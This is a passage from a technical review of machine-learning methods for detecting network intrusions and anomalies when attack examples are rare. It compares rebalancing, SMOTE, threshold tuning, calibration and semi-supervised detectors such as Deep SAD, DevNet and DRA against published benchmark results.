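where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of attacks and normal records, and s is a scaled measure of the signal in each class. Adding normal records makes this error worse. They contribute noise to the weights and push the average normal score far below zero, while the average attack score stays where it was, so a boundary at zero is much too close to the attacks.

The model gives the following errors for 20 attacks, 180 normal records and a signal of 0.3 in both classes:

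| Method | Change to the classifier | Error on new attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard training | – | 34% |
| Discarding 160 normal records | Weights contain fewer normal records | 17% |
| Margin adjustment | Weights use class averages instead of sums | 10% |
| Logit adjustment | Weights stay the same; boundary moves after training | 2% |

Logit adjustment subtracts a constant from the score of each class after training. It does best here because the 180 normal records give an accurate picture of normal traffic, and attacks stand out because they don't resemble it. Discarding normal records loses some of that information. Mor and Carmon's formulas suggest that discarding records never helps a classifier with well-chosen margins.

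This advantage depends on the signal and on how the classifier was trained. Mor and Carmon find that logit adjustment does better when the classes have equal signals or the larger classes have stronger ones, while margin adjustment may do better when the rare classes have stronger signals. If attacks had a signal of 0.5 and normal traffic had a signal of 0.05, the error would be 25% for logit adjustment without a learned offset and 12% for margin adjustment with one. Normal traffic that varies too much to have a clear centre might resemble this case. When training learns an offset freely and the two classes have equal signals, the methods are nearly equivalent, with errors of about 10% in the table's example. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result, in which only the offset needs repair.

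Mor and Carmon also tested the methods on photographs. With fixed features and between 5 and 500 training examples per class, most of the predictions held. When they retrained an entire neural network, the predictions held only partly. Their formula for the logit shift did slightly better than the usual formula on one set of classes and worse on two others.

### Why the best training mix is rarely 50/50

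Rebalancing often aims for equal numbers of attacks and normal records. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, show that this is generally not the best mix, and distinguish three sources of imbalance:

- intrinsic imbalance, the natural share of anomalies
- training imbalance, their share in the training data
- test imbalance, their share in the test data.

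In their model, all records come from one Gaussian cloud, and a hidden linear rule labels those beyond a boundary as anomalies. The position of the boundary determines the natural share of anomalies. A second linear classifier, the student, is trained to learn the rule from labelled examples, with some randomness in the training. Methods from statistical physics give an exact solution when the number of features is very large.

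When the training data contain very few anomalies, a student that labels everything normal makes few errors. A boundary far from the centre can produce this result in almost any direction, so there are many such poor solutions, and training tends to find one of them. With more anomalies in the data, labelling everything normal produces more errors, so the student has to learn the right direction. In the model, training at the natural share of anomalies was always suboptimal.

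Two opposing effects then push the best mix away from 50%. Anomalies cluster just beyond the boundary, so each one gives more information about the boundary's position than a typical normal record does, which favours using more anomalies. But when anomalies are very rare in the underlying data, the boundary lies far from most normal records. Many wrong boundaries fit in that gap, and extra normal records help to rule them out.

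The best share of anomalies in the training data depends on their share of the population, the number of training records per feature and the amount of randomness in training. With anomalies at 16% of the population and 1.1 training records per feature, the best share was slightly above half. Under some other conditions, it was below half. Pezzicoli and colleagues found consistent results in experiments with neural networks on photographs and on images of industrial products. They suggest tuning the share.

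The proportion of anomalies in the test set can distort that tuning. If anomalies are as rare in the test set as in nature, a student trained on few anomalies has the highest accuracy, because calling almost everything normal is nearly always correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal records classified as normal, does not depend on that proportion and was the best guide to whether the student had learned the right direction.

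Pezzicoli and colleagues apply their results to both reweighting and resampling, but their model keeps the total number of records fixed and draws new records for each mix. A higher share of anomalies therefore means more distinct anomalies. A developer with 50 recorded attacks can make attacks half of the training data only by duplicating them or discarding normal records, so the model may overstate how much rebalancing can help with small attack families.

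### How SMOTE creates new examples

SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new examples instead of copying old ones. It picks an attack xᵢ, finds its nearest neighbours among the other attacks (normally five), chooses one of them, xⱼ, and creates

x_new = xᵢ + u(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If one attack lasted 4 seconds and its neighbour 6, a value of u = 0.25 gives an artificial attack lasting 4.5 seconds. The same u applies to every feature, so the new example lies on the straight line between the two originals.

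The method is extremely popular. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper.

SMOTE has no effect on a linear max-margin classifier that separates the training data. It adds synthetic points on the line segment between two minority examples. If both examples have scores of at least the margin κ, so does every point between them, so the new points don't move the boundary. Mor and Carmon make the same observation about separable linear classification.

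Interpolation does affect other classifiers, such as decision trees, by filling the space between attacks. Whether this helps depends on whether points in that space would really be attacks. *ST-GAT* warns that when attacks form a small, noisy cluster, interpolation can produce near copies, which encourage overfitting, or points in regions that belong to other classes, which are in effect mislabeled. In the earlier example of attacks with either very short or very long connections, interpolating between the two groups would create synthetic attacks with connections of medium length, which may be normal.

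The artificial attacks also vary too little. If xᵢ and xⱼ were independent attacks, a point a fraction u of the way between them would have (1 − u)² + u² times the variance of the real attacks, which averages two thirds for u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Near neighbours are more alike than independent attacks, so interpolating between them reduces the variance less. As the number of attacks grows, the neighbours get even closer, and Intharah and colleagues cite a proof by Sakho and colleagues that SMOTE with its usual settings then tends to copy the originals.

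### SMOTE against a tuned threshold

*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) compared its method with moving the threshold. On a dataset of speech sounds, SMOTE combined with discarding common records gave a ROC curve above that of a single decision tree with a varying bias towards the rare class, so it improved the ranking. But a single tree is a weak classifier by modern standards.

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, found that balancing improved weak classifiers but generally not strong ones. Weak classifiers with SMOTE still performed significantly worse than a strong classifier without it. They recommend balancing in only a few situations, such as when the decision threshold can't be changed, and even then simple duplication works as well as SMOTE for strong classifiers. SMOTE could help all classifiers when developers already knew exceptionally good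 settings for it, but tuning on validation data did not find such settings.

Intharah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a newer benchmark, which compared SMOTE with no resampling across many combinations of datasets and classifiers. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of them by G-mean, the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of normal records passed. It did better in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by the area under the precision–recall curve. G-mean depends on the threshold, while the other two measure ranking. For random forests and gradient boosting (a family of methods that includes XGBoost), tuning the threshold without SMOTE gave a median G-mean about 0.04 higher than using SMOTE at the usual threshold.

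They also tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017.

Most of the evidence that SMOTE's variants improve on it comes from the researchers who proposed them. Of the 69 studies in the survey that propose a method for imbalanced data, SMOTE-based or not, 68 reported their own method as the best overall. Intharah and colleagues examined the evaluations in 71 studies. Only three of these studies compared resampling with moving the decision threshold, and about half chose settings using results on the evaluation data.

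*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) gives more favourable evidence from 45 tasks and four types of classifier. Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and adding SMOTE increased the gain to 0.076. The median gain was 0.026 with or without SMOTE, so the extra benefit was concentrated in a minority of cases. The combined gain was 0.170 for a neural network, 0.092 for random forests, 0.036 for gradient boosting and 0.005 for logistic regression. On the fraud dataset that prompted the study, SMOTE lowered F1 for both random forests and logistic regression.

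In intrusion detection, *Systematic Evaluation of Synthetic Data Augmentation for Multi-class NetFlow Traffic* (2024) found that most resampling methods slightly worsened performance, particularly on rare classes, although some combinations helped particular classifiers. In *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026), the rarest class contains attacks in which an ordinary user gains full control of a machine. SMOTE raised the detection rate for this class from 62% to 84%, but precision fell from 79% to 25%. For every 100 real attacks of this kind, the number of other records wrongly given the same label rose from 16 to 246.

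### Distorted probabilities

Rebalancing also inflates the predicted probability of an attack. If each attack counts w times as much as a normal record in training, a model that correctly fits the rebalanced data predicts odds of an attack that are w times the true odds. With w = 1,999, a flow with a 0.1% chance of being an attack receives a predicted probability of about 67%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), whose results Intharah and colleagues summarise, tested logistic regression for predicting medical risks. Discarding common records, duplicating rare ones and SMOTE all made the model strongly overestimate probabilities without improving the AUROC. Moving the threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as much. Carriero and colleagues (2025) found that uncorrected machine-learning models were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario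 they simulated. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the records it gives a 10% probability of being attacks really are attacks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) retested published clinical models and found that rebalancing often worsened their calibration.

Dividing the predicted odds by w should undo the effect of weighting, duplicating or discarding records. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) confirms that this correction works after discarding records but not after SMOTE, which also changes the distribution of features within the rare class. The study used random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.009. Discarding records increased the gap much more on a dataset with 70 common records for each rare one, from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so few training records remained.

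Refitting the probabilities on separate data reduced the gap by up to 66% and barely affected the ranking. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, however, refitting did not always correct the poor calibration caused by rebalancing. Poor calibration also has causes other than rebalancing. In the model of Lyu and colleagues, calibration worsened as the rare class shrank, even with the best margin ratio.

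Distorted probabilities cause problems when a system combines several detectors or weighs the probability of an attack against the cost of investigating it, but not when an operator uses one detector and sets its threshold from normal traffic.

### Why artificial attacks stay within known families

SMOTE creates artificial attacks by interpolating between two recorded ones, so the value of each feature lies between theirs. If every recorded attack has the same value for a feature, every artificial one does too, and SMOTE exactly reproduces a shortcut such as the attacking machine's packet lifetime. The recorded Heartbleed flows all have long waiting times between packets, so interpolating between them could not have produced the short connections that Jacobs and colleagues' forest failed to recognise.

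Even new attacks from the same family will often fall outside the range that interpolation covers. With 11 independent examples, a new attack has a 10 in 12 chance of falling between the lowest and highest values of any one feature. With 80 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is less than one in a million. Real features are correlated, so the true chance is higher, but attacks from an unseen family can differ from the recorded attacks much more than new attacks from the same family do.

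Interpolating between two different families could produce an attack that resembles a third, but only by luck. Lotfi and Lotfi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection*, treated all attacks as one class, so SMOTE could do this. They used half of the dataset UNSW-NB15, kept its four rarest attack types out of training, and used SMOTE to raise the number of training attacks from 50,506 to 927,641. The results varied between classifiers:

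| Classifier | Detection rate without SMOTE | Detection rate with SMOTE | Precision without SMOTE | Precision with SMOTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 83% | 94% | 87% | 86% |
| XGBoost | 59% | 81% | 89% | 86% |
| Logistic regression | 45% | 69% | 79% | 41% |
| Decision tree | 66% | 60% | 75% | 79% |
| Neural network | 25% | 20% | 22% | 20% |

These rates pool known and unseen attack types, and the unseen ones make up only about 11% of the test attacks. The forest's gain could come entirely from known types. Its final rate of 94% does imply that it caught at least about half of the unseen attacks, but without separate rates before and after, there is no way to tell whether SMOTE helped with those. (The published false-positive rate of 94% for this forest can't be right, since its precision and accuracy imply about 1%.)

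A more elaborate generator offers a more direct test. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network creates artificial records and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The study kept one attack family at a time out of training and measured how many of its attacks five kinds of neural network caught at a 5% false-positive rate. On NSL-KDD, the results for two families, in percent with standard deviations, were as follows:

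| Detector | Probes, original data | Probes, with artificial data | Remote break-ins, original data | Remote break-ins, with artificial data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN | 53.3 ± 1.0 | 54.6 ± 8.8 | 21.2 ± 7.4 | 26.9 ± 6.2 |
| DNN | 51.4 ± 4.7 | 72.5 ± 13.2 | 22.3 ± 8.0 | 28.4 ± 10.5 |
| LSTM | 44.9 ± 11.0 | 39.5 ± 10.3 | 11.6 ± 4.8 | 10.1 ± 2.7 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 53.5 ± 12.2 | 56.3 ± 10.1 | 28.0 ± 7.1 | 30.0 ± 4.3 |
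| CNN-LSTM | 31.0 ± 12.0 | 33.5 ± 11.1 | 36.0 ± 5.2 | 33.8 ± 4.7 |

Only one of the ten changes clearly exceeds the variation between runs, a 21-point increase for one network on probes. Seven of the ten detection rates with artificial data are below 50%. A generator trained on known attacks can smooth a detector's boundary around them, which may occasionally help with a similar family, but it has no information about how an unfamiliar attack works.

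### When rebalancing is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that many missed attacks are not new. If a classifier ranks the attacks of a known family above most normal traffic but misses them because its threshold is too high, lowering the threshold is the right repair and requires no new attack data. Lyu and colleagues' regime of moderate signal is an example.

This situation is common because many programs flag a record only when its predicted probability of being an attack exceeds 50%. Few attacks reach that level when they are rare and resemble normal traffic. Some products do not let the operator change the threshold, and rebalancing the training data then has the same effect as changing it. Where the operator can change the threshold, doing so is simpler and does not alter the predicted probabilities.

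Comparing the original and rebalanced classifiers at the same false-positive rate shows whether rebalancing has improved the ranking of examples or only moved the threshold. Suppose rebalancing raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% but also raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the original classifier also detects 80% at a 1% false-positive rate, rebalancing has only moved the threshold. If it detects 70% at that rate, the other ten points come from a better ranking.

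## Combining a model of normal behaviour with a few labelled attacks

Rebalancing adds no information about unfamiliar attacks, and an anomaly detector does not use the few labelled attacks, even though some of them will recur. Several methods therefore train on both normal data and labelled attacks. Researchers usually call these methods semi-supervised, although some papers use that term for detectors trained on normal data alone. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on images, where researchers can control which kinds of anomaly the training data contain.

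### Deep SVDD and distance from normal

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, is an anomaly detector that uses a neural network to turn each record x into a point φ(x). Training places normal records close to a fixed centre c. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. Train an autoencoder on the data and keep the half that compresses records.
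2. Pass the training records through this network and set c to the average output.
3. Adjust the network's weights to bring the training records closer to c.
4. Score each new record by its distance from c.

For n training records, the loss in step 3 is

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The anomaly score in step 4 is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖.

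To bring normal records together, the network has to rely on what they have in common and ignore what varies between them. An attack that lacks the common features tends to land further from the centre, but the loss does not guarantee this because it includes no attacks. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that an unrestricted network can also minimise the loss in a useless way, by mapping every input to the centre, which reduces all the distances to zero and gives every record the same score.

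Deep SVDD also works with network traffic, as in *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025). However, only tests on held-out attack families can show whether a model of benign traffic is enough to detect them.

### What a labelled attack changes in Deep SAD

Deep SAD, which Ruff and colleagues introduced, adds m labelled records to the n unlabelled ones. Its loss is

(1/(n + m)) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (η/(n + m)) Σ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

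The second sum covers the labelled records x̃ⱼ. The label ỹⱼ is 1 for a normal record and −1 for an attack, and η sets the importance of labelled records relative to unlabelled ones. If r is a record's distance from the centre, a normal record contributes r² to the loss and an attack contributes 1/r². Training therefore pulls normal records inwards and pushes labelled attacks outwards. With η = 1, the setting that Ruff and colleagues used in most experiments, the forces on a single record are as follows, leaving out the factor 1/(n + m):

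| Distance from the centre, r | Inward pull on a normal record, 2r | Outward push on a labelled attack, 2/r³ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

An attack that the network represents like normal data starts near the centre, where the push is very strong. The push fades as the attack moves away, so a few labelled attacks can't dominate training indefinitely. Ruff and colleagues also tried a simpler loss for attacks, −r², which has no lower limit, and training diverged.

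*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) notes that Deep SAD differs from Deep SVDD only during training, so both methods score records in the same way. Training can't move one attack without changing the network's weights, which also changes the scores of other records.

To illustrate the consequences, suppose a network has a single output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the centre is 0. In normal traffic the two features are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both weights start at 0.2, and an operator who accepts a 5% false-positive rate sets the threshold at 0.55. A labelled attack with features (2.5, 0) scores 0.5, so the detector misses it. Another attack, with features (0, 5), scores 1.0 and raises an alarm.

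Suppose training on the labelled attack raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The labelled attack then scores 2.5. Normal records also spread out along the first feature, so the operator has to raise the threshold to 2.0 to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The detector now catches the labelled attack but misses the other one, whose score hasn't changed.

Ruff and colleagues designed Deep SAD to generalise to new kinds of anomaly. An ordinary classifier relies on records in the same class resembling each other. This is reasonable for normal data, but anomalies may have nothing in common except that they are not normal. Deep SAD pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre of the normal data without requiring them to form a group.

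To test this, they used three collections of small images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They treated one class as normal, took labelled anomalies from one other class, and tested on all nine anomaly classes, eight of which were new. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three collections, Deep SAD had the best average result of the methods tested over the 90 combinations of normal and labelled anomaly class. An ordinary neural network classifier did poorly on new anomalies when it had few labels.

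Detection also improved as the labelled anomalies came from more classes, in another test where labelled images made up 5% of the training data (roughly 300). As the number of classes grew, the ordinary classifier eventually caught up on digits and clothing but not on CIFAR-10. Ruff and colleagues concluded that methods like theirs are always preferable when any labels are available.

### How many labels help: ADBench

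*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 methods on 57 datasets, most of them tables of features similar to flow records. Fourteen methods used no labels, seven were semi-supervised, and nine were ordinary classifiers. The main experiment varied the share of training anomalies that were labelled from 1% to 100% and left all other records unlabelled.

With 1% of the anomalies labelled, the median AUROC was 0.756 for semi-supervised methods and 0.608 for ordinary classifiers. With 5% labelled, the medians were 0.810 and 0.727. Most semi-supervised methods needed labels for only 1% of the anomalies to outperform the best method that used no labels, while most ordinary classifiers needed 10%. With many labels, the two groups performed about equally well.

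The difference probably arises because a semi-supervised method can get a useful score from the unlabelled records alone and then use the labels to correct it. An ordinary classifier has to learn the whole boundary from the labelled anomalies and the records it treats as normal. When only anomalies have labels, it has to treat every unlabelled record as normal, including the 99% of anomalies that are unlabelled.

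Some general-purpose classifiers also did well with few labels. At 1%, tree ensembles such as XGBoost had a median AUROC of 0.765, slightly above the semi-supervised median. Deep SVDD, which uses no labels, did worse than many simpler unsupervised methods. Han and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training deep models and choosing their settings without labels.

The 1% and 10% thresholds are shares of the anomalies, not the number of examples a detector needs. One per cent is ten examples in a dataset with 1,000 training anomalies but only one in a dataset with 100. The closest guide to an absolute number is the 20 to 50 faulty examples from the simulations by Wheat and colleagues.

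ADBench also doesn't test detection of unseen types. Han and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 70% training data and 30% test data, keeping the proportion of anomalies equal, so the test anomalies come from the same pool as the training anomalies. When only 1% of the training anomalies are labelled, some types may have no labelled example, but the published averages don't report results for those types separately. The results show that a few labels help find more anomalies from a known mixture, which is much easier than finding a new attack family.

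A second experiment suggests which kinds of anomaly benefit from labels. Han and colleagues generated four types from models of the normal data:

| Type of anomaly | How it differs from normal data | Best method without labels, compared with most methods that use labels |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Deviates from nearby records | Better |
| Global | Lies far from most records | Better |
| Dependency | Breaks the usual relations between features | Better |
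| Clustered | Forms a group away from normal data | Worse |

Clustered anomalies resemble each other, so a few labelled examples show what the rest look like. The flows of a single password-guessing campaign form such a cluster. Local anomalies can differ from normal data in many ways, and Han and colleagues suggest that a few examples can bias a detector towards some of those differences. The comparison favours the methods without labels, however, because it uses the best one for each anomaly type, chosen after the results were known. To make the same choice, an operator would have to know in advance which type to expect.

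Clusters also cause a problem for detectors that train on unlabelled data. When Han and colleagues repeated every anomaly six times, the AUROC of methods without labels fell by a median of 16.4%. It barely changed for the other methods, which had labels for all the anomalies in this experiment. Many methods without labels assume that anomalies are rare, and thousands of nearly identical attack flows violate this assumption.

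### Relative scoring bias

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested whether labelled anomalies of one kind help to detect other kinds. They compared a detector trained only on normal data with a version of it that also trained on labelled anomalies. To make the comparison fair, they gave each detector its own threshold, so that both had the same false-positive rate. They define the relative scoring bias as

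ξ = detection rate with labels − detection rate without labels.

A positive ξ means that the labels improved detection of a class of anomaly, and a negative ξ means that they worsened it.

The definition takes account of changes in the scores of normal records as well as anomalies. Let F₀(t) be the share of normal records that score at most t, let Fₐ(t) be the same share for one class of anomaly, and let 1 − q be the permitted false-positive rate. The threshold is then F₀⁻¹(q), and the detection rate is

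1 − Fₐ(F₀⁻¹(q)).

Labels can therefore reduce detection by lowering the anomalies' scores or by raising the highest scores of normal records, as in the two-feature example. Ye and colleagues also derived a bound on how much validation data is needed to estimate ξ. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many records, and the number required rises steeply as anomalies become rarer in the data.

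Their main experiment covered six detectors and three datasets. In each run, they chose one class as normal and one as the labelled anomaly, then measured detection of each of the other classes separately. All thresholds gave a 5% false-positive rate on normal data.

One dataset records the use of a mobile phone network's radio spectrum, including four kinds of misuse. Two are narrowband attacks with different signals, and two are wideband attacks with and without an obstacle in the way. Ye and colleagues trained the detectors on 20,000 normal measurements, with or without 2,000 labelled measurements of one attack. The table gives average detection rates:

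| Attack in the test data | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Deep SAD, trained with the 10 ms narrowband attack | Deep SAD, trained with the unobstructed wideband attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Labels for one narrowband attack made both narrowband attacks easy to detect, but detection of the two wideband attacks fell by 61 and 49 percentage points. The other three detectors trained with labels showed the same losses. Across all four, detection of the wideband attacks was between 38% and 54%, compared with at least 89% for the detectors trained on normal data alone. Training with a wideband attack caused no such losses, but it barely improved detection of the narrowband attacks.

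### When labels help and when they hurt

The pattern was similar for clothing. Ye and colleagues treated pictures of tops as normal and labelled 600 anomalies as shirts, as sneakers, or as an equal mixture of the two. The rows below follow the order of similarity to shirts:

| Class in the test data | Deep SVDD, normal data only | Deep SAD with shirts | Deep SAD with sneakers | Deep SAD with both |
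|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

When shirts were the labelled anomaly, the average detection rate over the eight unseen classes rose only from 38% to 40%, but detection of coats rose by 78 percentage points and detection of boots fell by 63. Results averaged over many classes, like those of Ruff and colleagues, can hide changes of this size.

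Ye and colleagues found that labels did the most harm when the labelled anomalies resembled normal data. Shirts look like tops, so the network has to change considerably how it treats small differences to tell them apart. Those changes also affect the scores of tops and of unrelated classes. Sneakers look very different from tops, so the network needs fewer changes to learn to flag them. The spectrum data fit this explanation, because the narrowband attack was much closer to normal use than the wideband attack.

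The explanation is plausible, but the pattern has exceptions. After training with sneakers, the hypersphere classifier, another detector in the study, caught 11% of trousers, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD. Training with both shirts and sneakers kept detection from falling for boots and sandals but not for trousers, of which Deep SAD caught 5%.

The experiments also used one labelled anomaly for every ten normal training examples, which is far more labels than an analyst may have. With only a handful of labels, the gains and losses might both be smaller. But labels did the most harm when the anomalies resembled normal examples, and this is also when operators most need them, because a model of normal traffic alone has trouble catching such attacks.

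One way to avoid the losses is to keep the original detector and raise an alarm if either detector flags a record. In the spectrum experiment, combining Deep SVDD with the Deep SAD model trained on the narrowband attack would catch at least 93% of every attack class, but the false-positive rate could rise from 5% to as much as 10%. To keep it at 5%, an operator would have to set stricter thresholds for both detectors, which might reduce the gain.

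### An ordinary classifier that learned a colour

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, show how badly an ordinary classifier can generalise when its training anomalies share one obvious feature. They used Colored-MNIST, in which every handwritten digit appears in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal, and everything else was an anomaly. They trained a neural network to distinguish normal images from anomalies, but the only anomalies in the training data were blue.

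This classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 on anomalies of all colours. The same kind of network reached 0.98 when it trained on normal digits and coloured letters from a separate collection, without real anomalies. Using unrelated data as substitute anomalies is called outlier exposure. The letters came in all seven colours, so the network could not separate them from normal images using blue as the cue.

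The average AUROC of 0.75 includes the blue anomalies, which are one sixth of the total. If the classifier ranked them perfectly, its average on the other five colours was only 0.70.

Liznerski and colleagues also trained a second network to alter anomalies until the classifier classified them as normal. The altered versions of the blue anomaly they show looked roughly like red digits or the digit one. The altered versions of anomalies in other colours, such as a cyan five, did not look like normal digits. This suggests that the classifier had learned to associate blue with anomalies, but not what makes a digit normal.

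Deep SVDD, which models only normal data, averaged 0.77 over seven versions of the Colored-MNIST task. The fall from 0.98 to 0.75 is not a comparison between a classifier and a model of this kind. The advantage came mainly from a good supply of substitute anomalies, the coloured letters, and it is less clear what could serve that purpose for network traffic.

### Deviation networks and DRA

The deviation network, or DevNet, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses labelled anomalies to train the score directly. It draws reference scores from a standard normal distribution and measures how many standard deviations, z, a record's score lies above their mean. With y = 0 for a normal record and y = 1 for an anomaly, the loss is

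(1 − y)|z| + y max(0, a − z),

where the margin a is typically 5. Training keeps normal records near the reference mean and raises the labelled anomalies to at least five standard deviations above it. Beyond that point an anomaly contributes nothing more to the loss. But the loss still depends only on normal records and the labelled anomalies, so it gives no direct reason for an unseen type to score highly.

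Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, found that DevNet tended to overfit the anomalies it was shown. Their alternative, DRA, uses one neural network to extract features from an image and four small scoring modules, each with a different task:

| Module | Training task |
|---|---|
| Seen anomalies | Separate normal images from the labelled anomalies |
| Artificial anomalies | Separate normal images from altered copies or unrelated images |
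| Residuals | Find anomalies from the difference between an image's features and the average of five normal images |
| Normality | Recognise normal images as a whole |

All four modules use the deviation loss. DRA adds the scores of the three anomaly modules and subtracts the normality score. For most datasets, DRA creates the artificial anomalies by cutting a rectangle out of a normal image, changing its colour and pasting it elsewhere. The anomaly modules score small patches of an image and average the scores of the most suspicious 10%, because a defect may occupy only a small part of the image.

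Ding and colleagues evaluated the method in two settings. In the general setting, the labelled anomalies are a random sample of all types, so the test may contain no unseen type. In the hard setting, the labelled anomalies all come from one class, and the test excludes that class. The hard setting is much closer to training on one attack family and testing on others.

The table shows AUROC in the hard setting with ten labelled anomalies, averaged over different choices of the labelled class. KDAD is a detector trained only on normal images. The reweighted classifier uses focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the classifier predicts poorly.

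| Images | KDAD, no anomalies | Reweighted classifier | DevNet | DRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.761 | 0.847 | 0.935 |
| Metal nuts | 0.734 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| Fabric (AITEX) | 0.580 | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 0.737 | 0.646 | 0.702 | 0.766 |
| Surface of Mars (Mastcam) | 0.644 | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.695 |
| Digestive tract (Hyper-Kvasir) | 0.403 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.844 |

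KDAD, which uses no labelled anomalies, did better than the reweighted classifier on three of the six datasets and better than DevNet on two, although both of those methods were trained with ten labelled anomalies. DRA did better than KDAD on all six, by between 0.029 and 0.441. The largest gain was on the medical images, and it is partly due to a very poor baseline, because KDAD did worse than guessing there.

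DRA still did worse than KDAD in some tests on the solar cell data. When the labelled anomalies came from one of the two defect classes, DRA's AUROC was 0.731, compared with 0.796 for KDAD. With a single labelled anomaly instead of ten, DRA's average AUROC fell to 0.703. DevNet, also with a single labelled anomaly, did worse than KDAD on three datasets, and its AUROC on the Mars images was 0.511, barely better than chance.

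The artificial anomalies didn't always help either. Adding that module reduced performance on the medical images in the hard setting, and Ding and colleagues suggest that they may have differed too much from the real anomalies. SMOTE can fail for the same reason. Cutting and pasting parts of normal images produces many kinds of anomaly that are missing from the labelled examples, but it only helps to detect real anomalies that change the image in similar ways.

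### Anomaly heterogeneity learning

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, tried to reduce overfitting by making the detector practise on unfamiliar data during training. Their method, AHL, can use the features and loss of DRA or DevNet. It works as follows:

1. Divide the normal images into three clusters.
2. Build seven small datasets from different combinations of two clusters, the labelled anomalies and artificial anomalies.
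3. Train a separate model on part of each dataset. Keep back a different normal cluster, half of the labelled anomalies, and artificial anomalies made by a different technique.
4. Use the models' errors on the data kept back to improve one final detector. Give more weight to models that appear to generalise well.
5. Restart the seven models from the final detector's weights, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

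A change therefore improves the final detector only if it helps on data that the seven models were not trained on. In the hard setting, however, all the labelled anomalies belong to the same class. Those held out from training are the same type as those used for it, so only the artificial anomalies can stand in for unseen types.

With ten labelled anomalies in the hard setting, adding AHL to DRA raised the AUROC on all six datasets, but only by 0.003 to 0.032, with an average gain of about 0.015. The AUROC was still low on the fabric and Mars images, at 0.747 and 0.721.

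Differences between runs of the same method were almost as large. Zhu and colleagues retrained DRA with its original code, and its AUROC differed from the published figures by up to 0.023. On the medical images, AHL scored 0.032 more than the retrained DRA but only 0.010 more than the figure Ding and colleagues had reported for DRA. Each result is an average of three runs, so the size of the improvement on any one dataset is uncertain.

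A stronger model of normal data can improve detection more than making better use of labels. Zhu and colleagues also compared AHL with PatchCore, which trains without anomalies and compares each part of an image with stored parts of normal images. In the general setting, with ten labelled anomalies, AHL scored higher on six of the eight datasets with results for both methods. PatchCore scored higher on the other two, which were solar cells (0.916 to 0.850) and MVTec AD, a collection of manufactured objects and materials (0.992 to 0.970). KDAD scored 0.744 and 0.863 on these two. Comparing a semi-supervised method only with KDAD would therefore exaggerate the benefit of labels.

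The DRA and AHL studies use only images and report only the AUROC, not detection at a low false-positive rate. Flow records have no obvious equivalent of moving a rectangle from one part of a picture to another, so a developer would have to invent other ways to produce artificial attacks.

### Few-shot intrusion detection

Much of the recent work in network security instead uses few-shot learning, which aims to recognise a new attack class from a small number of labelled examples. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2022 to 2026. Studies that reported the number of examples most often used five per class.

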